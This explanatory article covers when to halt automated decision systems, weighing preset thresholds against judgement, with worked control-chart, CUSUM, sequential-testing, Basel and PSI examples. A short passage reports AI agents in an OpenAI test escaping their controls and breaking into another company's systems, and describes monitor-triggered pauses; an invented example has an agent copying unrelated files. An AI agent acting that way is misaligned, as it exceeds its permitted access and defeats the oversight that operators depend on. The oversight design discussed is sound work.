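# Halting automated decision systems: stopping thresholds set in advance versus judgement at the time

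## What it means to halt an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions or actions, with little or no human review of each one. Trading firms, public agencies, hospitals, software companies and AI developers all run such systems and must decide when to stop one that goes wrong. An organisation can set a measurable threshold in advance and halt the system when it reaches that threshold, or it can leave the decision to people once trouble appears. Many do some of both.

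EPIC's *What's in a name?*, a survey by an American privacy group, reports no consensus among lawmakers on how to define automated decision systems. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, limits the term to solely automated decisions with significant effects in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Western Australia's law also covers decisions that a person makes in reliance on a preliminary step by the software, according to the WA Government's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making*. The wider definition suits a discussion of halting, because an official who approves hundreds of computer-generated recommendations a day may add little to any of them.

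Three examples show the range of automated decision systems. A trading program contains what the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls an investment decision algorithm, which determines which financial instrument to buy or sell. The order can reach the market before any trader has looked at it. Benefit-fraud software gives each welfare claim a score, and the agency investigates the claims with the highest scores. The score therefore largely determines who is investigated, even if an official signs the letter. The legal scholar Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An agent has direct access to tools such as code, file systems and browsers, so it can delete a file, whereas a chatbot could only describe how.

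### Kinds of halt

A halt is any stop to a system's operation, from a pause of a few minutes to permanent removal. For an AI model, the term includes pausing its training or release. Suspension stops the system temporarily and leaves it intact. Rollback restores an earlier version, so the service continues without the faulty change. Restriction is a partial halt in which the operator closes the system to some users or switches off one of its capabilities. Withdrawal permanently removes the system from use.

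Legal texts categorise these actions a little differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on the most expensive AI systems, lists slowing a system down, disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes "withdrawal", which means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from "recall", which means getting back or disabling a system that organisations already have. Under those definitions, a withdrawal alone would leave existing copies running.

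Halts also differ in how much they stop. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In hardware, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) warn in *AI Kill Switches* that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption.

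An order to restrict who can use a system can lead to its suspension for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it suspended access to both models for all users. Part of the suspension lasted until July 1.

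A halt does not undo what the system has already done. An agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has sent to other programs, and a clean stop has to cancel each of these.

### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule states in advance what is measured, the level that triggers action, what that action is, and who or what carries it out. A complete rule also states how much evidence the measurement needs and what someone must show before the system may run again. The table breaks two rules into these parts. One is from the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, which requires firms to limit how often a trading strategy can repeat. The other is an invented rule for a benefit-fraud score.

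| Part | What it settles | Limit on repeated trades | Invented rule for a fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity to watch | Number of times the strategy has executed | Share of flagged claims that caseworkers clear on review |
| Level | The value that triggers action | A number the firm chooses beforehand | 40 per cent |
| Amount of evidence | How much data the reading needs | A running count; one crossing is enough | At least 200 reviewed claims |
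| Action | What happens at that level | The trading system goes out of service | The agency switches off the score and picks claims by hand |
| Authority | Who or what carries it out | The trading system, automatically | The head of the fraud unit |
| Restart condition | What must come before a restart | A designated staff member re-enables the system | A fresh sample of 200 claims shows a share below 30 per cent |

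The trading rule is nearly complete, but it has two gaps. It leaves the stopping threshold to the firm, and it specifies what kind of person may restart the system but not what that person must check first.

A rule can also have more than one threshold. The agency might set a warning level at 30 per cent, which triggers an investigation or a restriction, and keep 40 per cent as the critical level, at which it halts the score altogether.

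A kill switch provides a way to halt a system but doesn't determine when to use it or who decides. Feldgoise and colleagues define it as a means for an organisation to rapidly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. This definition leaves open how strong the belief must be and who must hold it. Under the "Kill functionality" article of the European trading regulation, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The article mentions no loss, error count or other condition for doing so, though a separate article on business continuity requires the firm to have a policy for using the function.

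British bank supervisors make the same separation. In a statement on algorithmic trading, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) expects firms to have controls that stop trading and require manual intervention before it restarts. It also expects a written procedure that identifies who may restart trading and sets out points with "a bearing on the decision to stop and restart trading". These points may be only considerations for a person to weigh, so a firm's procedure could meet the expectation without setting any threshold.

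An organisation can have a switch for halting a system but lack clear ownership of it or policies for its use. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British markets, examined ten firms in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but in some cases the firms had poorly defined, and not documented, who owned those controls. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that AI companies without the right policies have "no prayer in a kill switch system".

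The House bill, despite its title, goes somewhat beyond a switch. It sets triggers, among them unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt. It contains no restart condition. Once the Secretary determines that a triggering incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, but whether to do so remains a matter of judgement.

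### Discretionary halts and the scale between rule and judgement

A discretionary halt is one that people decide on case by case, with no threshold fixed beforehand. They may well use numbers to decide. If a manager stops a system because she thinks a loss of two million euros is too much, the halt is discretionary as long as nobody had set two million as the limit. A clerk who stops the system because the loss has reached a written limit is carrying out a stopping rule. The definition does not depend on whether a person or a program stops the system.

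The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic is a good example of judgement at the time. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, but it had not published a level of risk at which it would act. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

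Pure cases are rarer than the definitions suggest, as three invented ones show.

An operator at a brokerage watches a trading program buy the same share for the fourth time in a minute. The program has not crossed any limit, but she thinks the pattern looks wrong and presses the stop button.

At a second brokerage the program adds up its own losses. When they reach two million euros, it cancels its open orders and shuts down, and no human takes part.

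At a software company, monitoring software detects an AI agent copying files unrelated to its task and alerts two engineers. The agent loses its access to the company's systems unless one of the engineers shows within thirty minutes that the alarm is false.

The operator's halt is discretionary, but somebody decided earlier that she could press the button without asking permission. The loss limit is a rule set in advance, but it also depends on people, who chose the two million, will decide when the program runs again, and may be able to override the limit. The software company's default-stop rule lies between the two. The system halts unless a named person shows within a set time that the alarm is false. The company fixed the trigger, the deadline and the outcome in advance, and left the engineers to judge only whether the alarm is genuine.

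The choice of default matters a great deal. Suppose the company kept the alarm, the engineers and the half hour but reversed the default, so that the agent kept running unless an engineer confirmed the danger. If both engineers were asleep, a harmful agent would then continue, whereas the original default would have stopped the agent even if it was harmless.

OpenAI has adopted something close to the first version. It overhauled its response system after AI agents in one of its tests escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Because people still have to pause it, the default depends on how reliable the staff on duty are. The company says it aims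 for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

### False stops and missed stops

Any of these arrangements can fail in two ways. A false stop halts a system that was working acceptably. A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that was doing serious harm, or a delay in halting it.

Perez illustrates both missed and unnecessary stops with a much simpler machine, the escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. But pressing the emergency stop unnecessarily can also injure people, because the stop is abrupt. A conspicuous button makes missed stops less likely but unnecessary ones more likely. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator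 buttons because it feared that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

Measured levels involve the same trade-off. Suppose that, under the invented rule for the fraud score, caseworkers clear between 20 and 45 per cent of flagged claims when the score works properly, and between 35 and 70 per cent after a data fault. A reading of 40 could come from either condition. If the agency lowers its halting level from 40 to 35, it will catch every fault but halt a sound system more often. If it raises the level to 45, it will almost never halt a sound system, but it will miss faults that produce readings between 35 and 45. No level prevents both errors while the ranges overlap, although a statistician can estimate how often each will occur.

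To reduce both false stops and missed stops, the agency has to change something other than the threshold level. A better measure might separate the two conditions more cleanly. A larger sample would narrow both ranges, because a share of 800 claims varies less by chance than a share of 200. But a larger sample takes longer to collect, and a faulty score keeps flagging people in the meantime. Beyond a certain point, collecting more evidence prevents false stops but delays necessary ones, and a late halt counts as a missed stop.

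The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, which varies widely between systems. Stopping the fraud score needlessly sends caseworkers back to choosing claims by hand, which is slow and lets some fraud through, while failing to stop it when needed exposes claimants to undeserved investigations. A trading firm that halts needlessly loses business and may be left holding positions it meant to sell, while a firm that halts late can lose money on every further order. The halt itself can also do damage, and the European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. Perez gives chemical plants as the extreme case, because a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control and an abrupt halt can release them.

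A false stop and a missed stop may also harm different people. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that shutting down an AI system carries competitive and operational costs, and that companies' incentives do not favour using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. A company bears the losses from its own false stops, but its customers or strangers may bear much of the harm from a missed one, which gives the company a reason to set its stopping threshold too high or to wait too long.

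### Perez's four questions

Perez poses four questions about any arrangement for stopping a risky technology, and applies them to AI incidents and existing laws. The first, technical affordances, is what people can interrupt, how quickly and with what side effects. The second, interruption authority, is who may do it and against whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts when someone raises, confirms or disputes the alarm. On an escalator, a button stops the machine at once, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and a layperson knows enough to act. A chemical plant needs a staged shutdown, qualified operators, thresholds that technical standards specify in advance, and certified expertise. With AI agents, the developer, the company using the agent and the operator of the computers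 can each stop only part of the system, and knowledge of the harm is scattered among them. In the June 2026 dispute, Anthropic plainly had the means to cut off access. The parties disagreed over authority and evidence, and above all over who should make the final judgement on the models' safety. Answers to the first three questions can be written into a stopping rule, but the fourth is settled less openly, through the choice of who sets the measure and the level.

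## How warning and critical levels are set

An organisation usually sets the warning and critical levels of a stopping rule in four steps. It chooses a measure, estimates how much the measure varies while the system works normally, sets the critical level according to the harm it can tolerate, and sets the warning level low enough to leave time to act. It can calculate the normal variation from data, but how much harm to tolerate is a value judgement.

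The measures that track harm most closely are often available only late. du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, discuss bank scorecards, which estimate each loan applicant's chance of default. If a bank approves 100 customers and expects five to default within twelve months, it must wait that long to learn whether the scorecard was right. Banks therefore also check whether current applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build the scorecard, which they can do immediately. But a change in the applicants does not prove that the predictions have got worse. An audit, in which staff recheck a random sample of decisions, takes days instead of months and counts wrong decisions directly.

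### Control charts

The standard tool for telling normal variation from trouble is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to monitor factory output. It plots a measure at regular intervals around its normal average, with limits above and below. Engineers commonly put a warning limit at two standard deviations from the average and an action limit at three. A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a reading and the average.

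When readings follow the normal distribution, about 4.6 per cent fall more than two standard deviations from the average and 0.27 per cent more than three. A process with nothing wrong will therefore cross the two-deviation limits about once in 22 checks and the three-deviation limits about once in 370. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the average wait for a false alarm as 1/α checks, where α is the chance that one check raises a false alarm. It gives the average wait to catch a real change as 1/(1 − β) checks, where β is the chance that one check misses the change.

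Course notes from Auburn University explain that chart designers keep α this small because false alarms are expensive and disrupt manufacturing. Different costs would justify different limits. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer says there is "nothing magic about plus minus 3 sigma" (sigma is the standard deviation), and suggests moving the limits outwards if false alarms cost a factory a lot and bad parts cost it little.

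### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a week, and staff recheck a random 400 of them. Past audits show that 5 per cent are normally wrong, which is 20 in an average audit. The share of errors varies by chance from one audit to the next, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.09 percentage points. Adding two standard deviations to the average gives a warning level of about 7.2 per cent, and adding three gives a critical level of about 8.3 per cent.

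Errors come in whole numbers, so an audit reaches the warning level at 29 errors and the critical level at 34. (Thirty-three errors make 8.25 per cent, just short of the unrounded level of 8.27.)

Under the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each error count, a sound system has a 3.1 per cent chance of a false warning each week and a 0.21 per cent chance of a false stop. That is a false warning about every 33 weeks and a false stop about every 483 weeks, or nine years. These rates differ a little from Shewhart's. This rule reacts only to high readings, which on a bell curve would halve the usual rates to 2.3 and 0.13 per cent, but counts of rare errors have a longer tail on the high side, which raises the rates again.

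Suppose a data fault raises the true error rate to 8 per cent. The system then makes 600 more wrong decisions a week, but the weekly audit finds an average of 32 errors, two below the critical level. Under the binomial distribution, each audit has a 38.2 per cent chance of reaching that level, so the fault lasts 2.6 weeks on average and causes about 1,570 extra wrong decisions before the halt. In 9 per cent of cases, five audits in a row miss the critical level, and the system is still running after 3,000 extra wrong decisions.

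These figures assume that errors occur independently. Real errors often come in clusters, as when one corrupted file spoils dozens of decisions, and the weekly share then varies more than the formula predicts. An organisation with a long run of past audits can use the spread of their results instead. A level borrowed from another organisation may be unreliable. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used simulated hospital data to test a monitor for gaps in error rates between groups of patients. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated set of patients it watched than on the disease. They conclude that an alarm level tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another.

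### Fitting the levels to the harm

The calculation that produced 8.3 per cent used only the normal error rate and the size of the audit, so it ignored the harm a wrong decision does. To account for that harm, the organisation can calculate the level from the number of extra wrong decisions it is prepared to accept.

Suppose the organisation will accept an average of 1,000 errors after the error rate rises to 8 per cent. At 600 errors a week, it must catch the fault within 1.67 weeks on average, so each weekly audit must have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the critical level. The table shows that a critical level of 31 errors achieves this.

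| Errors that trigger action | Share of audit | Average wait for a false alarm | Weekly chance of action at a true rate of 8% | Average extra wrong decisions before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7.25% | 33 weeks | 74% | 820 |
| 31 | 7.75% | 87 weeks | 60% | 1,000 |
| 34 | 8.5% | 483 weeks | 38% | 1,570 |

Lowering the critical level from 34 errors to 31 adds about one false stop every two years and prevents about 570 wrong decisions each time such a fault occurs. If such faults occur about once every two years, the organisation should choose 31 whenever a false stop is less harmful to it than 570 wrong decisions. The case for the lower level is weaker if faults are rarer.

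The warning level depends on how fast trouble grows and how long people need to respond. If the error rate tends to rise by half a percentage point a week and an investigation takes two weeks, the warning level should be one point below the critical level. With a critical level of 8.3 per cent, the warning level is 7.3 per cent, close to the two-deviation level. With a critical level of 7.75 per cent, it is 6.75 per cent, or 27 errors. A sound system will then produce a false warning about every 14 weeks, which may be often enough for staff to start ignoring warnings.

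A warning level gives much less protection against sudden faults. If the error rate jumps from 5 to 8 per cent, with the warning level at 29 errors and the critical level at 34, the first alarm is a halt in 52 per cent of cases. An organisation that fears sudden faults should therefore prepare its fallback in advance, because it may get no warning before a halt.

### Larger audits and running totals

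Lowering the critical level catches faults sooner but causes more false stops. A larger audit can also catch faults sooner, while keeping false stops about as rare as before. If staff recheck 800 decisions a week, the standard deviation falls to 0.77 percentage points and the three-deviation level falls to 7.3 per cent. The weekly chance of catching an 8 per cent error rate then doubles to about 76 per cent. Rechecking 1,600 decisions a week, four times the original audit work, raises that chance to about 98 per cent and reduces the average number of extra wrong decisions to a little over 600.

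Another improvement keeps the sample at 400 decisions but also takes earlier weeks' results into account. Three consecutive audits with 29, 31 and 30 errors all stay below 34, but such a run would be very unlikely if the true error rate were still 5 per cent. The NIST engineering handbook warns that having every point inside the limits doesn't show that a process is under control, because the points may still form a suspicious pattern.

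The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, turns this idea into a rule. In the form given by *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the upper running total after check i is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k),

where yᵢ is the distance of the new reading from the normal average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted at every check. Ordinary readings pull the total back towards zero, and a sustained rise pushes it up until it passes a limit, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the size of the change the chart is meant to catch. This choice gives the fastest detection of that change for a given rate of false alarms. A smaller k suits smaller changes but reacts slowly to large ones.

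For the audit, a chart designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 per cent subtracts 26 from each week's error count and adds the result to a running total. The figure 26 is halfway between the 20 errors expected normally and the 32 expected after the rise. Suppose the organisation halts the system when the total reaches 9. Audits with 30 and then 31 errors would bring the total to 4 and then 9, triggering a halt, although neither audit reaches the simple rule's limit of 34. An exact calculation gives an average delay of about 2.2 weeks after the rise, compared with 2.6 under the simple rule, and about 1,300 extra wrong decisions instead of 1,570. False stops are also slightly rarer, at about one in 565 weeks.

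The gain is modest because a jump to 8 per cent is large, nearly three standard deviations, and a single audit has a fair chance of catching it. The method helps more with smaller changes. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, compares the two charts for a shift of one standard deviation, with both set to give a false alarm every 370 checks. The Shewhart chart takes about 44 checks on average to detect the shift, and the CUSUM chart takes about 10. In the audit, a shift of one standard deviation would be a rise to 6.1 per cent, or some 220 extra wrong decisions a week, which could continue for months under the simple rule.

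CUSUM limits involve the same trade-off between false stops and delay. A higher limit, h, makes false alarms rarer, but the running total then takes longer to reach it after a real change.

### Why repeated looks raise false stops

Even if a false alarm is unlikely at any one check, the chance of at least one grows with repeated checks. The 34-error rule has a 0.21 per cent chance of stopping a sound system in any given week, but a 10 per cent chance over a year. The chance of at least one false warning in a year is 80 per cent. If the organisation watches ten unrelated measures with equally strict critical levels, the yearly chance of a false stop rises to about 66 per cent.

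A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of measures. With ten measures, it would raise the critical level in the audit from 34 errors to 38 and lower the weekly chance of catching an 8 per cent error rate from 38 to 16 per cent. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms in a test of software that looks for changes in incoming data, but the paper's detailed results list identical false-alarm counts with and without it.

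Medical statisticians have studied a related problem since the 1960s. In a clinical trial comparing two treatments, researchers may examine the results several times as patients accumulate. If there is no real difference between the treatments, a single test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding one. Testing five times and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to about 14 per cent. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2024) give a figure of 22.6 per cent for five independent tests. The tests in a trial are not independent, as *Sequential Analysis* explains, because each one includes all the earlier data, so the error grows more slowly.

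The chance of a false positive keeps growing with the number of looks, however. Slides for the University of Washington (2023) version of the course give 19.3 per cent for ten looks and 24.8 per cent for twenty, and a false positive becomes certain if the looks continue indefinitely.

The solution is to set a stricter threshold at each look, so that the total risk across all looks stays at 5 per cent. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson, a student of the statistician Peter Armitage, gave clinicians a simple table of adjusted levels. Two later schemes became standard. Stuart Pocock's 1977 scheme uses the same strict level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 scheme requires very strong evidence early and relaxes almost to the ordinary 5 per cent level by the end. Trial committees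 treat such boundaries as guidance and may depart from them.

The table gives the values for five looks from *Sequential methods and trial protocols* and shows how they apply to a five-week trial of a new version of the decision system. The organisation audits 400 decisions a week, pools all the audits so far, and compares the total with the normal 5 per cent.

| Look | Pocock: significance level | Error share needed to stop | O'Brien–Fleming: significance level | Error share needed to stop |
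|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 7.6% | 0.000005 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 6.9% | 0.0013 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 6.5% | 0.0085 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 6.3% | 0.0228 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 6.2% | 0.0417 | 6.0% |

If the new version really has an error rate of 8 per cent, the Pocock boundary has a 60 per cent chance of stopping it after the first week, and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary only about 9 per cent. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires stronger evidence to stop early, which makes sense when the danger is declaring a drug effective too soon but is less attractive when each further week harms people. According to the 2023 Washington slides, a trial can use a different boundary for harm than for benefit, and an organisation testing software can do the same.

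Both schemes need a planned number of looks, but most automated systems run indefinitely. One option is to set the level by the average wait for a false alarm, as control charts do. Another is to use a test whose error guarantee holds however long the monitoring lasts. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents such a method for models that predict probabilities, and recommends that users set its significance level by their long-run tolerance for false alarms rather than by convention. The method also raises an alarm when predictions become more accurate, so a rule that halted the system at every alarm would sometimes halt it after an improvement. The paper suggests checking the direction of the change after an alarm.

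### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors have used a graded scheme built on these ideas since the 1990s. Many banks use a value-at-risk model to estimate how much they could lose on their trading positions in a day. At the 99 per cent level, the loss should exceed the estimate on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors call each such day an exception and count them over 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce two or three.

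The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts the number of exceptions into three zones in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The yellow zone starts at the lowest number for which a correct model has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance is at least 99.99 per cent. The Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the same boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. The following table is derived from the probabilities it publishes.

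| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (covers 99% of days) | Model covering 98% | Model covering 97% | Model covering 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single threshold because no count keeps both kinds of error low. A cut-off at five exceptions would reject 10.8 per cent of correct models and still accept 43.9 per cent of those that cover only 98 per cent of days. A cut-off at ten would almost never reject a correct model, but it would accept 78 per cent of those that cover only 97 per cent of days. These small shortfalls in coverage matter because, if trading results follow the bell curve, a correct estimate of the possible loss is nearly 25 per cent larger than one that covers 97 per cent of days.

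In the green zone the supervisor normally does nothing. In the yellow zone, under the 1996 framework, the supervisor presumed that the bank must hold more capital unless the bank could show that its model was sound. The bank could cite a day of extraordinary markets, for example, but an error in its calculations would count against it. In the red zone the increase was to be automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, such as an abrupt change in market behaviour that caused many exceptions at once. The Committee admitted that the test was "limited and imperfect" but preferred a clear framework to "a purely judgmental standard".

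For the bank as a whole, most of these responses make the model more expensive to use without halting it. The rules for individual trading desks come closer to a stopping rule. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99 per cent level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level, can no longer use its model to calculate capital and must switch to a standard formula. Both limits are nearly five times the number that a correct model should produce. The desk can return to its own model only after it has stayed within both limits over the past twelve months and reached the green zone in a separate test, which compares the model's daily profits and losses with those from the bank's main pricing systems.

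### Levels that rest on convention

Many levels in everyday use have no such calculation behind them. The population stability index, or PSI, is the measure that banks use most often to check whether current applicants still resemble earlier ones. The bank divides applicants into groups, by income for instance, and compares each group's current share, Pⱼ, with its share when the bank built the model, qⱼ:

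PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ).

The index is zero when the shares are identical. A widely used rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a text by Edward Lewis, treats a value below 0.10 as no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a small change, and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. If two groups start out equal, the index reaches 0.10 when the split is roughly 66 to 34 and 0.25 when it is roughly 74 to 26. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a software maker's guide, instead calls 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one.

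These fixed levels ignore sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, set out the earlier result that, when nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n). Here B is the number of groups, and m and n are the sizes of the two samples. With ten groups, the formula gives these values for an unchanged population:

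| People in each sample | Average PSI | Value that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

The first row is only a rough guide, since Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 people in the smaller sample, but a level of 0.10 would raise constant false alarms with 100 people in each sample. With 10,000 in each, it is nearly thirty times the value needed to show a change. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, also find that fixed levels signal the need for a new model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. Minitab's guide says that the index tends to rise with sample size, but under the formula it falls when the population is stable.

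Singh's test shows the effect in small samples. He drew daily batches from an unchanged set of census records and raised an alarm whenever the index reached 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 150 records, it went off on about 12 days; with 200, on fewer than two; and with 300 or more, on none.

Adjusting the level for sample size doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial change statistically significant, whereas the rule of thumb at least measures the size of the change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of a bank's customers who are male rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. With 100,000 customers, a standard test finds this change statistically significant, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of it.

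They also describe a measure that ties the level to possible losses. It compares the largest relative change in any group's share with a limit that the bank chooses. The limit should be stricter where an inaccurate scorecard could cost more. The bank can set a lower limit for investigating the change and a higher one for rebuilding the model.

None of these measures shows whether the scorecard's decisions have become worse. Two changes in the applicants may cancel out, or a change may occur among people the bank would reject anyway. A bank that halted its scorecard whenever the index reached 0.25 would be acting on a sign of possible harm.

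### Levels set by deliberation

A group can also agree on a level after discussing what its members are willing to tolerate. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes this for software that controls traffic lights, heating in public buildings and electricity cuts. Under the proposal, city officials and a civic board, as well as engineers, could suspend a system and switch to a tested fallback.

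One of its measures is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to a protected group with the harm to everyone else, after allowing for differences in demand. A ratio of 1.2 would mean the group loses 20 per cent more of the electricity it needs than other customers. Mushkani's example triggers are a ratio of 1.2 and 30 minutes a day in which people with disabilities cannot use a service. Engineers could halt a system for up to four hours in an emergency. A city official could pause it for 72 hours when a measure passed its agreed level, and the civic board could hold it for 30 days if the harm was serious or persistent.

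City staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants helped choose the measures and rehearsed the procedure, but they did not endorse any numbers. Mushkani wants each city to set its own levels through public deliberation and tests of how different levels would work. So far he has tried the scheme only on simulated data. In one simulation, the fallback started when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passed 60 seconds, and it cut that wait from 90 seconds to 56 while adding six seconds to the average vehicle delay.

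Deliberation, unlike a control chart, can settle how much inequality or delay residents will accept, but it can't show how often a measure will cross the agreed level by chance. Suppose a weekly audit of 400 decisions covers two groups equally, and the true error rate is 5 per cent for both. Each group will have about ten errors in an average week, and the first group's count will be at least 1.2 times the second's in about one week in three. With a sample this small, a city that used 1.2 as a trigger would repeatedly suspend a system that treated both groups alike. To avoid this, it could keep the 1.2 trigger but collect several months of audits before deciding whether to suspend, or act on a single week's audit only when the ratio was much higher.

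## The argument for fixing the stopping point in advance

However an organisation arrives at a level, fixing it in advance is worthwhile only if it works better than the judgement of the people in charge when trouble appears. The case that it does has five premises:

1. When a halt is due, those in charge have reasons to continue that they would have rejected beforehand.
2. They can foresee this.
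3. People apply a level fixed earlier more consistently than they exercise fresh judgement.
4. Some harm spreads faster than people can deliberate.
5. Outsiders can check whether an organisation has complied with a stated level, but not whether it has followed an unstated judgement.

The conclusion is that the organisation should fix the level in advance. The first two premises support this only together, because people who could not foresee their later reluctance would see no need to guard against it. The other three are separate reasons. The conclusion follows from any of the five only if someone can name a suitable measure and level before trouble starts.

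### Premise 1: reasons to continue

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a course of action as the evidence against it grows. The best-known experiment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as financial officers of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development, and others learned that another officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, which showed that the chosen division had either recovered or declined further. They then split another $20 million between the two divisions.

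Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division a larger share of the money after bad results (64.8 per cent, or about $13 million) than after good ones (46.0 per cent, or about $9.2 million).

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Armstrong and his co-authors adapted Staw's case to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, the students reinvested 54 per cent of the money after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation to 365 people, who invested more in the division that was doing better, whoever had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,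 lists a further attempt from 2022 as mixed.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) closely repeated the original study with 400 American adults. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants allocated to the division chosen first.

| | Participant made the first choice | Another officer made it |
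|---|---|---|
| Good results | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad results | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Bad results made people invest less, the reverse of Staw's finding. But whether the results were good or bad, participants who had made the first choice gave their division more than those who had inherited it. Premise 1 requires only this weaker effect, that the people responsible for a system carry on longer than a newcomer would. The experiment may overstate it, because participants who picked a division presumably thought it the better one, while those who inherited the choice had no such opinion. Some of the gap may therefore reflect honest belief.

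Staw's case also couldn't show that reinvesting was a mistake because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students lacked the information to make an economically sound choice. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, 1989) gave 123 employees of an engineering firm a problem with clearer odds. In it, the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget pursuing a customer who now seemed likely to buy elsewhere. Spending the remaining $40,000 offered a 20 per cent chance of recovering the full $100,000, an average return of $20,000. The results conditionally supported the idea that a manager who did not authorise the spending is more willing to stop it.

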